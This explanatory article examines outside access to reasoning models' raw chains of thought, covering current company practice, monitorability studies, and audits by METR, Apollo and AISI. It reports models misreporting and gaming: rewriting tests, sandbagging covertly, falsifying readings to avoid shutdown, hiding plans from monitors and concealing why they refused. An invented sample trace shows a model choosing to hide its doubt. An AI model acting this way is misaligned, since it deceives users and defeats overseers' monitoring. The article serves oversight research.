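# Giving auditors and researchers access to the raw reasoning of AI models

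## What users see, what is withheld, and what access could mean

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Most companies that sell the strongest reasoning models show customers only a summary of this text, or none of it. Some researchers want vetted outsiders, such as auditors, safety researchers or regulators, to be able to read the original while ordinary users continue to see summaries. How useful this access would be depends on the details, including what exactly the companies withhold now.

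### How a reasoning model works

An ordinary language model starts its answer immediately and produces it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In 2022, researchers at Google Brain and the University of Tokyo found that models did far better at maths when "Let's think step by step" was added to the prompt. The largest gain was 340%, according to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), from the newsletter Asimov's Addendum. Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to work this way without the prompt. They give the model many problems, score the results, and adjust the model towards the kind of reasoning that scored well.

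OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced the model o1, reports that o1 learned to catch its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and drop an approach that wasn't working. On the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the USA Mathematical Olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average with one attempt at each. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model that answers without this kind of reasoning, solved 12%.

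A model's reasoning can be longer than its answer. In an example from Google Cloud's documentation page *Thinking*, Gemini 3.5 Flash solves x² + 4x + 4 = 0 and uses 886 of 1,525 tokens for thinking. According to OpenAI's current guidance to developers, thinking through a hard problem can take tens of thousands of tokens.

A raw trace is the chain of thought exactly as the model produced it, with nothing shortened or filtered. A summary is a shorter text, usually the work of a second model, that users see in its place. Companies rarely publish a trace together with its summary, so here is an invented pair. The question and the wrong date come from an example in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), by Chen, Sritharan and colleagues: how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025? The raw trace might read:

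> Need the launch year, then subtract. Hubble was 1992, I think. Or 1990? There was a repair mission in 1993 and it had been up for a while by then. Can't check. 1992 sounds right, go with that. 2025 − 1992 = 33. Don't bring up the doubt, just give the number.

And the summary:

> I recalled the year in which the Hubble Space Telescope was launched and subtracted it from 2025, which gives 33 years.

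Hubble was launched in 1990, so the correct answer is 35. The summary describes the steps accurately, but readers would assume the model had recalled the date. The trace shows that the model guessed the date and decided not to disclose this.

### How the hiding began

When OpenAI released o1 on September 12, 2024, its announcement printed the model's chain of thought for several selected problems and explained, in a section headed "Hiding the Chains of Thought", why users would not see any others. OpenAI argued that if the chain of thought is legible and faithful (that is, if it reflects the computation that produced the answer), the company can read it to check for problems such as the model manipulating its user. It added that this works only if the model writes freely, so the company must not train the chain of thought to follow its policies or to please anyone. OpenAI hides the chain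 of thought because, without that training, it may contain things the company would not want to show customers.

OpenAI also listed user experience and "competitive advantage" among its reasons, and conceded that the decision had disadvantages. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want rivals to train their own models on o1's reasoning, a practice known as distillation. As a developer who builds on such models, he was unhappy with the decision.

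The monitoring argument supports hiding the raw reasoning from users and having somebody read it, but it doesn't require that reader to work for OpenAI. The competitive argument applies to anyone who might let the text leak, including outside auditors and researchers.

People who used o1 in ChatGPT saw a summary of its reasoning. Developers who used the model through its API did not get even a summary, although they paid for every reasoning token, according to the newsletter Asimov's Addendum. The Chinese company DeepSeek then released its R1 model with the full chain of thought visible. Users liked this, and Asimov's Addendum credits R1 with putting pressure on Western developers to be more open.

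Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, returned its full thinking to developers. The next generation, Claude 4, returned summaries, according to *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), a page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, which resells the models. Up to Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's programming interface sent a summary by default. From Opus 4.7 onwards, it sends an empty field unless the developer asks for the summary.

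### What the companies show now

The table below shows current practice. The information on the programming interfaces of the three largest American developers comes from their own documentation (Anthropic's *Thinking*, OpenAI's guide to reasoning models and Google's *Gemini thinking*). The column on apps, and everything on the other companies, comes from a March 2026 survey by Chen and colleagues.

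| Developer | App | Programming interface, by default | Programming interface, on request | Date of interface information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Summary | No reasoning text | Summary | November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Summary | No reasoning text on newer models | Summary | November 2026 |
| Google | Summary | No reasoning text | Summary | May 2026 |
| xAI | Summary | No reasoning text | No reasoning text | March 2026 |
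| DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral | Raw trace | Raw trace | Raw trace | March 2026 |

Tables like this go out of date within months, and some are wrong when published. Chen and colleagues list Anthropic's interface as returning raw reasoning for Claude Opus 4, two months after AWS had described Claude 4 models as returning summaries. The mistake is easy to make because the field containing Anthropic's summary is called "thinking". Anthropic's documentation now says that what a developer sees there is "never the raw chain of thought". Google's wording is similarly confusing. The Google Cloud page says at the top that its Agent Studio displays "the full thinking process", but further down it describes the same display as thought summaries, an "abbreviated output".

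DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral have all released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Whoever runs a model on their own machine can read each token as it appears, so the developer cannot hide the chain of thought. The same is true of OpenAI's open-weight family, gpt-oss. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI offers the raw text for analysis and safety research, but tells people who build products on the models not to show it to their users, since it may contain harmful material or reveal instructions the builder meant to keep private. This is already a two-tier arrangement, but it depends entirely on whoever runs the model choosing to follow the guidance.

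### Summaries, empty fields and sealed copies

Customers of a closed model may receive a summary of its reasoning, an encrypted copy, or an empty field, often more than one of these at once.

A separate model writes Anthropic's summaries, and the reasoning model never receives them. Even when the field is empty, the model has reasoned and the customer pays for all of that reasoning. OpenAI and Google bill the same way and report the number of reasoning tokens, so a developer can tell how long the reasoning was but not what it contained.

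Companies send customers an encrypted copy of the model's reasoning because a model in the middle of a long task needs its earlier reasoning to continue, and the companies would rather not share it in readable form. The copy is a long string of characters, which the customer returns with the next message and the company decrypts on its own servers. Anthropic and Google call this string a signature. OpenAI sends something similar to customers who don't store their conversations with the company. In mid-2026, McCanna, who uses Anthropic's coding agent, looked for the model's reasoning in the logs on his own computer and found a 600-character signature with no text. He warned readers to consider this before promising anyone an audit trail. He also reported that full thinking output was then available under an enterprise agreement. According to Anthropic's November documentation, no display setting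 returns it.

Companies have made encrypted reasoning harder to extract. Some customers had found that they could get the model to print its decrypted reasoning by editing the earlier part of a conversation. In response, according to Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking*, its newest models reject an encrypted block if anything before it has changed, and most of them also ignore a block from another account. The page gives distillation as the main reason and adds that the blocks can contain private information. OpenAI discards reasoning that turns up under another organisation, also to guard against distillation. Asking Claude to repeat its internal reasoning in its answer may lead to a refusal, which Anthropic labels "reasoning_extraction".

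Only the raw trace lets an auditor check what the model wrote. A summary is the work of two models, so when it shows nothing awkward, the auditor cannot tell whether the reasoning was bland or the summariser left something out. An empty field gives the auditor nothing to read, and an encrypted copy shows that a record exists but cannot be read without the company's key. Even the raw trace records only what the model wrote, which may differ from what it computed.

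Summaries do more than conceal the raw reasoning. Chen and colleagues gave nine experienced users a raw trace containing errors and asked them to find the mistakes. Several complained that the trace was too long and repetitive to follow, and asked for something more concise. A summary suits someone who wants to know roughly how the model reached its answer, but it may not suit an auditor, whose job is different.

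### Five sources of traces

Suppose a company agrees to open its raw traces to outsiders. Which traces? A phrase like "access to the chain of thought" could refer to any of five bodies of text:

1. **The evaluator's own prompts.** An outside evaluator, meaning a person or organisation that tests the model without working for its developer, sets the tasks, and the company sends back the raw trace with each answer.
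2. **The developer's tests.** These are the transcripts of the evaluations that the company ran itself, on which its published safety claims rest.
3. **Internal use.** The company's staff use the model every day, and some copies work as agents, carrying out long tasks on the company's systems with little supervision.
4. **Training runs.** The model wrote these traces while reinforcement learning was still changing it.
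5. **Customers' conversations.** Here the model was working for the public, and the traces may repeat whatever people told it.

An evaluator controls its own prompts, but the company holds all the other records and so can influence which of them an outsider can read.

These sources differ in how easily they reveal whether a model planned to cheat. OpenAI has reported that its reasoning models became better at exploiting flaws in their tasks, particularly in coding. For example, a model that has to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests. OpenAI points out that people cannot realistically check more than 10,000 lines of expert code by hand for such tricks. If the model planned one, its reasoning trace may state the plan in a sentence.

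If an outside evaluator sets a model a thousand coding tasks, reads every trace and finds no plan to cheat, that finding holds for those thousand tasks. The model may still have cheated to earn its score in the developer's own tests, where the tasks may have had loopholes that the evaluator's lacked. The finding also reveals little about agents inside the company, which may work for hours with permissions they wouldn't have in an outsider's test. Customers bring half-broken projects and vague instructions that an evaluator might never think to write.

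If the scoring during training favoured chains of thought that looked innocent, the thousand clean traces could mean that the model has stopped cheating, or that it has stopped writing the plan down. The finished model's traces look the same in both cases, and the evaluator would need training records even to know that the problem might exist. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses OpenAI's admission that in some training runs for recent models, the graders, which are models that score the work and so steer the training, could see the chains of thought. It mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences and notes that Anthropic had made the same kind of mistake. An outsider who could only send prompts to the finished models would have had no direct way of discovering these mistakes.

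Training records full of plans to cheat would also not prove that the released model cheats, because later training may have removed the habit. An auditor who wants to know how the released model treats the public needs reasoning traces from its work for the public, or a good argument that traces from another source are similar enough.

Reading a model's traces is also different from having access to its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its activations (the numbers it computes while running), which would let an outsider probe the computation itself. Still, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Guest, 2026) recommends that qualified third parties get details of a model's architecture along with its chain of thought, because some designs can do part of their reasoning in activations and never write it down.

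## Why outsiders might need the raw text

In June 2025, the newsletter Asimov's Addendum argued that outside auditors should be able to examine a model's reasoning after its release, when lawyers, doctors and programmers are already relying on its answers. It proposed three measures short of full publication: full traces for businesses that use AI in critical work, enough data for safety researchers to test whether reasoning predicts bad outputs, and a record that regulators could audit.

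A month later, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) described the chain of thought as a promising but fragile way to catch misbehaviour. Its authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They urged developers to measure monitorability, meaning how well an observer can detect a model's misbehaviour from its reasoning and actions, and to publish the results. They made no recommendation on whether users should see the text.

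The argument for letting vetted outsiders read raw traces needs four claims to be true:

1. Traces reveal misbehaviour that answers and actions do not.
2. Summaries lose part of that information.
3. The developer's own reading is not enough, because the developer has an interest in the result and nobody else can reproduce its scores.
4. Outsiders can read traces well enough to add something.

Of these claims, the best supported is that reading a model's reasoning is useful to outsiders, and the least supported is that the raw trace is more useful than a summary.

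### What the reasoning adds to the actions

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model's plans tend to show up in its chain of thought. The first is that a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it has to write a token. For longer work it must use its own text as working memory, so at least part of a plan that needs many steps appears in that text. The second is that models often write their plans down even on easier tasks that don't require it. This second reason is less dependable, because training could remove the habit.

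*CoT Monitoring*, published by an OpenAI team in March 2025, is an early example. It shows the reasoning of a model assigned to fix a small code repository. The reasoning revealed reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

To find out how much reasoning helps in general, OpenAI ran a study called "Monitoring Monitorability", with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes the design. One model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The evaluations come in three types:

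- **Intervention.** The researchers change something in the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to say whether the change influenced the answer.
- **Process.** The task has only a few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires a particular theorem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- **Outcome-property.** The researchers can check some property of the result independently, such as whether a program cheated its tests, and the monitor has to predict it.

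A monitor could catch every cheat by flagging everything, so the score has to penalise false alarms too. OpenAI uses a measure called g-mean². *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which reuses six of OpenAI's evaluations, defines the g-mean as the geometric mean of sensitivity (the share of misbehaving runs that the monitor catches) and specificity (the share of innocent runs that it leaves alone). Squaring it removes the root:

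g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

Suppose a model attempts 100 coding tasks and cheats on 50 of them. These figures are invented:

| What the monitor sees | Cheating runs caught | Honest runs cleared | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions alone | 20 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 |
| Reasoning alone | 40 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |
| Both | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |

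A monitor that flagged all 100 runs would score 1 × 0 = 0. Adding the reasoning to the actions raises the score from 0.36 to 0.81, a gain of 0.45. This is the relevant comparison for access, because an auditor who receives the reasoning will usually have the actions too.

In almost every setting OpenAI studied, monitors did substantially better with the reasoning alone than with the actions and final outputs alone. Longer chains of thought were easier to monitor. The reasoning was much less useful in an evaluation called Scruples, which tests for sycophancy (bending an answer to please the user). OpenAI reran the evaluations on its 2026 models. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), monitors that could see the reasoning, with or without the actions, again did substantially better than monitors that saw only the actions.

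METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) is the best source of catch rates from outside OpenAI. METR, an independent evaluation group, gave AI agents an ordinary task and a secret side task to complete without alerting a monitor. The main task might be to find a vote count on Wikipedia, and the side task to install a software package with a known security hole. There were six main tasks and nine side tasks. The monitors, which were also AI models, rated how suspicious each transcript looked, and METR set the alarm threshold so that 5% of innocent runs would trigger it.

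When the agent was GPT-5, monitors that could not see its reasoning caught 52% of the runs in which it completed the side task. When they could also see the raw traces, which OpenAI had supplied, they caught 80%. With specificity fixed at about 0.95, that is a rise from roughly 0.49 to 0.76 on OpenAI's scale. METR did not test monitors that saw only the reasoning.

Some of the side tasks help explain the gain. For example, a model can count the odd numbers in a short list entirely in its reasoning, so its only visible action is writing one number in a notes file. METR's strongest monitor tended to fail on such runs. But the test was small, and METR made no special effort to get the agents to hide well. Many acted suspiciously in plain view, so the figures may not hold for a model that is good at concealment.

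A model's actions are sometimes better evidence than its reasoning. In one of OpenAI's later tests, the model had to do a coding job while secretly sabotaging the company's systems, for example by disabling monitoring. Monitors that saw its actions detected this significantly better than monitors that saw only its reasoning. Switching off a safeguard is incriminating whatever the model was thinking. Reasoning matters more when misbehaviour looks like an honest mistake. OpenAI's example is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, where a wrong answer looks the same whether the model couldn't do better or chose not to.

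### When the trace leaves things out

The main objection to relying on traces is that they may not be faithful to what the model computed.

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, tested this on 12 open-weight reasoning models. He gave them multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key, and collected 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong answer the hint suggested. He then searched the reasoning trace and the answer in each case for words related to the hint.

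| Where the hint came up | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have found a mention of the hint in about a third of cases, compared with nearly nine out of ten for someone who read the traces. For OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, 93% of the traces mentioned the hint and none of the 819 answers did. Young's method probably overcounts mentions in the traces, though, because his keywords include common words such as "pattern" and "source", which can turn up by chance in a text of several thousand words. A model may also mention a hint without admitting that it followed it.

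Other results suggest the traces are less reliable. Young cites an Anthropic experiment by Chen and colleagues (a different Chen from the one who surveyed what companies show) in which the traces of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often didn't mention that a hint had swayed the model. For some types of hint, they mentioned it only about 25% of the time.

Another difficulty with hint experiments is that the model might have picked the same wrong answer without the hint. OpenAI therefore runs each question 30 times with the hint and 30 times without it. If a model picks answer C in 20% of the runs without the hint and in 80% of the runs with it, the hint accounts for 60 of the 80 percentage points, or three quarters of the C answers. Nobody can tell which of the C answers the hint caused, so OpenAI scores the monitor on the whole batch.

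OpenAI answers the objection by arguing that monitoring does not require complete faithfulness. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The trace is incomplete, but any monitor that knows this fact can still follow the working. A trace fails as evidence only if it omits something that the monitor needs and can't supply.

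This seems right, but it makes traces much better at showing that a model intended to misbehave than at showing that it didn't. If a model writes that it will rewrite the tests and then does, an auditor has good evidence of intent. An auditor learns less from a trace that mentions no such plan, and how much less depends on how often that model leaves its plans out.

Models seem to be more candid in their traces than elsewhere. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output* reports that models that knew of a monitor were worse at concealing their intentions in their thinking than in reasoning they wrote in their answers.

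### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

How much a trace reveals also varies from model to model. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) warned that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought.

OpenAI first tested Astra without asking it to hide anything. Monitors that read only its reasoning scored lower than they had with Sol for most trace lengths, and so did monitors that saw everything. Most of the decline occurred because Astra wrote less reasoning, and sometimes none. The gap mostly closed when Astra's traces were long, though it persisted in a few environments. Astra's wording was also vaguer in places. On coding tasks with impossible requirements, it tended to describe its workaround as ordinary code modularisation, while Sol was more explicit about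 bypassing the requirement.

Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but this was only partly good news. In two environments, Astra's answers disclosed more about what had influenced them. In another, Astra leaked confidential figures just as Sol did, but hid them less skilfully.

The change was larger when OpenAI asked the model to control its reasoning. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions about how to write its chain of thought 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. In one example, OpenAI asked Astra a trivia question and told it to think about anything else. Astra filled its trace with descriptions of sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly.

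OpenAI also told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions Astra deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

In another test, OpenAI had Astra attack a decoy server. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught every attack until OpenAI told Astra that such a monitor was present. Astra then wrote much less reasoning, and none at all for some successful attacks. A monitor that also saw the actions still caught all of them.

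These results need some caution because most come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to misbehave or hide. Greater control over reasoning also does not consistently mean lower monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared the two across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the instruction and the evaluation. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could disguise reasoning it needed. When Astra had to solve hard maths problems in secret during a programming job, a monitor with full access always noticed.

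But Astra can now solve more problems without written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, estimated that Astra can solve competition maths problems at the 31-minute level about half the time without writing any reasoning. The figure for Sol was under four minutes. AISI noted that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

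Supporters of access can reply that falling monitorability makes outside checks more urgent, which is a good reply while traces still contain useful information. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter traces, and outsiders could test that explanation by comparing traces of the same length from both models. This matters because making a model think for longer might fix short traces but not evasive ones. OpenAI has also said it will not accept further decline beyond some limit unless it has new ways to demonstrate alignment. When it published the card, it had not yet explained how it would apply this commitment. Outsiders could check whether OpenAI keeps it.

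The reply fails when the relevant reasoning is no longer in the text. An outsider who reads an empty trace learns only that it is empty, which the developer already knows. Access could even do harm if the company presented the outsider's clean report as evidence of safety. Korbak and colleagues warn that monitoring can create a false sense of safety when a model can do its harmful reasoning in its activations. The reply is also weaker if a model can recognise an auditor's test and adjust what it writes. Outside checks are still needed in both cases, but they would have to rely more on actions, activations or training records than on the chain of thought.

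### How much a summary loses

If summaries kept everything that mattered, auditors could work from those and companies could keep the raw text private. There is little evidence on whether they do. A good test would give the same monitor the same runs without reasoning, with a summary of the reasoning, and with the raw reasoning. OpenAI's tests compare monitors given the reasoning, the actions or both, but they don't include a monitor given summaries.

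METR's experiment comes closest to comparing raw traces with summaries. Besides GPT-5, it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which it had only summaries. Giving monitors the summaries raised their catch rate by 6 percentage points, from 72% to 78%, compared with a gain of 28 points from GPT-5's raw traces. METR suggests the use of summaries may be part of the reason for the smaller gain, but the monitors already caught Claude often without its reasoning, so they had less room to improve. The two sets of runs were also not directly comparable.

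*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries with the hidden reasoning and found the reasoning more detailed. Any summary leaves out detail, so this finding doesn't show how often a summary would omit a passing remark about fooling a grader.

OpenAI also has some indirect evidence. It asked models follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" Monitors got less information from the models' replies alone than from the replies and the reasoning behind them. This suggests that text meant for users leaves out information. Summaries are a different case, since the model that writes them may have other instructions.

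Summaries can also be missing. When AISI tested Astra through the interface customers use, up to 80% of the summaries were missing from long simulated cyberattacks. AISI had intended to use summaries to monitor the model in its cyber evaluations, and warned that gaps this large could undermine this monitoring.

In 2025, Asimov's Addendum observed that no tools existed for checking a summary against the full chain of thought. Anyone who wants to make that check needs both texts, so even a company that wanted to persuade auditors that summaries are good enough would have to let an outsider read a sample of raw traces.

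### Why the developer's own reading may not be enough

OpenAI reads its models' reasoning on a scale that no outsider could match. Its monitors cover all of Astra's work with tools, including training runs, evaluations and customers' use. It also has its own reasons to catch an agent that might damage its systems. It reported the decline in Astra's monitorability on the day it released the model, so it doesn't suppress every unwelcome result.

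The conflict of interest lies more in the judgements that follow. The company chooses the tests, explains why a score fell, decides how much decline is acceptable and decides whether to sell the model. An outsider has to take much of this on trust. For instance, OpenAI is "fairly confident" that significant pressure on the chain of thought during training did not cause Astra's new control over it. OpenAI had already discovered that graders accidentally read chains of thought in earlier training runs, so an independent check would be worth having.

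Part of OpenAI's case for releasing Astra also depends on evidence from the chain of thought, which had become weaker. The company replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks with both models and judged the chain of thought to identify serious misbehaviour. Astra received 34 flags, against 73 for Sol. If Astra's chain of thought contains fewer admissions of misbehaviour, that could explain part of the improvement. OpenAI's examples involve visible actions, such as using a credential without permission, so the monitors weren't relying on admissions alone. An outsider with the full records could read a sample of the unflagged runs and estimate how many cases of misbehaviour the monitors had missed.

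Reproducing the scores is harder still. In April 2026, Guan and colleagues released most of the datasets in OpenAI's suite and the code for the g-mean² score, but withheld evaluations that depend on private or restricted data. Outsiders can run the released part on open-weight models, but not on closed models, because they don't have the raw traces. OpenAI had the same problem with its competitors' models. Its 2025 comparison could include only outside models that disclosed their full reasoning, and the only one from Anthropic was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was old by then.

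Even careful researchers can easily get monitorability scores wrong. In OpenAI's original study, monitorability on a sandbagging test appeared to fall late in a training run. Guan and colleagues later found that the fall was a statistical artefact. The model had mostly stopped sandbagging, so the score measured how well monitors could detect a behaviour that rarely occurred. METR has corrected its GPT-5 figures twice. It first reported that reasoning raised the catch rate from 39% to 92%, then from 30% to 88%, and since July 2026 from 52% to 80%, which roughly halved the gain. If an outside group and the developer can both make mistakes of this size, a single unreplicated score isn't a strong basis for a decision about release.

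Letting outsiders read the raw reasoning could also make it less reliable as evidence. Korbak and colleagues declined to recommend showing traces to users because complaints, lawsuits and bad publicity might push developers to train the reasoning to "look safe". A few readers bound by confidentiality would create less of this pressure than millions of customers, but they would still create some if their reports became public and embarrassed the company. Access therefore works best alongside a check that the developer isn't training the model to write more presentable traces.

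### Whether outsiders can read the traces

METR's experiment shows that an outside group can get useful information from raw traces, though METR worked under restrictions. At OpenAI's request, it used only OpenAI's models to monitor the GPT-5 runs with visible reasoning. It also had to limit those runs to tasks that were already public, because the interface that returned raw traces did not let it opt out of data storage.

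Nobody can read thousands of long traces by hand, so outsiders would depend on AI monitors, as METR did. How well these monitors work depends on what they have to find. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight monitors found errors in reasoning. It used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty traces caught and the share of sound traces cleared. Guessing scores 0.5. The monitors averaged 0.637 without the correct answer to the problem and 0.796 with it, but almost all the improvement in catching errors came from traces that ended in a wrong answer. When a trace had faulty reasoning but a right answer, giving monitors the correct answer made no detectable difference to whether they caught the error.

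The monitors were also easy to mislead. When the researchers supplied a false "correct" answer that conflicted with a sound trace, the share of sound traces flagged rose by 58 percentage points, and the monitors usually reported a mistake partway through. They would therefore be of limited help to an auditor trying to verify a difficult argument. Spotting a stated plan to cheat is probably easier, since the monitor doesn't have to be able to solve the problem. METR's results are more relevant to that task.

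Better monitors also extract more information from the same text. OpenAI found that extra thinking time improved a monitor's results more when it could see the chain of thought. An outside group with a strong model and enough computing power should benefit as much as the developer would.

The developer does have more context than an outsider. AISI could generally understand Astra's raw reasoning but found it compressed, with more unclear phrases than in earlier models. It expected some of these phrases to make sense to a reader with the right background knowledge, such as OpenAI's internal categories for cybersecurity requests. An outsider who receives the raw reasoning without that background may mistake company jargon for concealment, or overlook something an employee would recognise.

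Outsiders also need traces from more than one model to tell whether things are getting better or worse. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had two days of access to Astra's visible chain of thought and measured how often it included a suspicion of being tested. Apollo had never had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it compared the result with the older GPT-5.5 instead.

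## What outside readers of raw reasoning have found

Most published findings from the raw reasoning of closed models come from two groups, METR and Apollo Research, and most concern OpenAI's models. Both groups also saw what the models did, and METR could ask the companies questions, so any given finding in their reports may depend heavily on the reasoning or very little.

### Whether GPT-5 was holding back

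Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR spent three weeks assessing whether the model could be dangerous if it acted on its own. Capability tests alone can't settle this, because the model might be sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). So METR asked for the model's raw reasoning and got it for some tests. According to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, METR ran a monitor built on o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, over 789 runs. The monitor found no clear evidence of sandbagging.

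If that means zero cases in 789 runs, a standard rule of thumb puts the true rate below about 3/789, or 0.4%, with 95% confidence. This assumes that the monitor never misses a case and that the runs are typical. If the monitor catches only half the cases, the limit doubles to 0.8%. If the model never writes such plans down, the result gives no limit. METR had some reason to think that a complicated plan would appear in the trace. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes separate experiments in which models sometimes needed their chain of thought to make use of a clue. In those cases, the trace almost always contained enough for a monitor to notice.

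The automated review also found many cases of cheating. METR's staff read some traces by hand and noticed that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned that it was in a test and changed its approach to suit the kind of test it thought it was in. The search for sandbagging had not targeted this behaviour. GPT-5 correctly named the METR task it was working on in one run, but guessed the wrong test or organisation in others.

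METR followed this up by planting fake labels in some tasks. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the result that GPT-5 refused more often when a label described the task as a test of dangerous hacking abilities, or indicated that the tester wanted a refusal, but its final output rarely mentioned the label. One trace that METR published contains a reference to the label, a decision to refuse and an instruction not to mention the label. METR controlled the labels, so it could have measured the change in refusals without traces. But in an ordinary test, somebody reading only the answers would have seen the model refuse a dangerous request and probably given it credit for that.

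The clean result on sandbagging also depended on whether training had rewarded GPT-5 for innocent-looking reasoning, which no trace could show. METR therefore gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist". OpenAI replied that there had been no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, that it had no particular reason to think the traces were less monitorable than METR would assume, and that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results. METR said this background made it much more confident than it had been in earlier evaluations. OpenAI later discovered that graders had accidentally seen the chain of thought in some training runs, which shows that a company can give an assurance like this in good faith and be wrong.

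METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, strategically mislead them about its abilities, or copy itself and survive outside human control. METR based much of this conclusion on the model not being capable enough. The reasoning traces and the checklist made it less likely that the model had deliberately scored low.

### Lies, mistakes and suspicion

Apollo Research tested GPT-5 for deception before its release, with rate-limited access to its reasoning. Apollo ran 26 evaluations and collected more than 4,600 samples. GPT-5 acted deceptively in about 4% of them, half the rate of OpenAI's earlier model o3. Apollo later tightened its definition of deception in one environment, and the rates fell to 2.5% for GPT-5 and 5.1% for o3.

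One of the tests gives the model a measuring tool and asks it to report the readings to an auditor. An honest report would get the organisation shut down. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 gave a false reading in 3% of runs when its instructions stated the goal mildly, and in 21% when they stated it strongly. Apollo could count these without the traces because it knew the true readings.

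The traces did help show what kind of falsehood each one was. When GPT-5 had a strong goal, it typically reasoned that the goal overrode its usual honesty, while with a mild goal it often persuaded itself to accept the false figure. When asked for the temperature of a refrigerator, it made up a "backup refrigerator" and a temperature for it. In some cases like this, other parts of the reasoning described the action as deceptive. Someone who saw only the report might have attributed the invention to language models' ordinary tendency to make things up.

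Apollo also counted how often GPT-5 wrote in its reasoning about being tested, which nobody could have counted from its actions alone. The model reasoned about how the environment would score it in 48% of samples, and recognised a test of its alignment or honesty in 14%.

These counts are easy to misread. In the system card, Apollo reported that awareness was less common in runs where the model deceived, which suggested that GPT-5 behaved better when it suspected a test. Apollo then redid the analysis and withdrew the claim. The pattern came from differences between environments. If a model often deceives but rarely suspects a test in one environment, and does the reverse in another, pooling the two makes suspicion appear to go with honesty, even if it makes no difference in either environment. One coding task where awareness was rare had contributed to the effect, and its deception rate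 fell from 57% to 2.1% under the stricter definition. Apollo found no significant relationship within most environments, and in one, aware runs were more likely to be deceptive. Apollo still could not rule out that GPT-5 behaves better in tests than elsewhere.

### Words that nobody could explain

Some passages in GPT-5's reasoning were hard to read. METR repeatedly found the word "marinade", as in "we also must ensure marinade", and could not work out what it meant. Other passages broke into fragments about "illusions" and things that "overshadow".

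OpenAI's o3 did this too. In 2025, Apollo and OpenAI worked together on a study of scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate. Schoen and colleagues, who carried out the study, published a trace in which o3 repeats the same odd phrase several times, then resumes normal reasoning. The word "marinade" also appeared in o3's traces.

The raw text seems most necessary for this finding, because a summariser is meant to turn the reasoning into readable sentences and would probably have removed the evidence. The finding also matters for monitoring, since a monitor that can't interpret a word can't tell whether it is harmless. People outside METR have only short samples. Sato, who works there, listed some longer extracts from the traces among the passages cut from METR's public report on GPT-5.

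### Internal models at four companies

Early in 2026 METR moved from testing one model before its release to assessing the agents that companies use internally. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and answered questions about how they used and monitored those models. METR assessed whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust.

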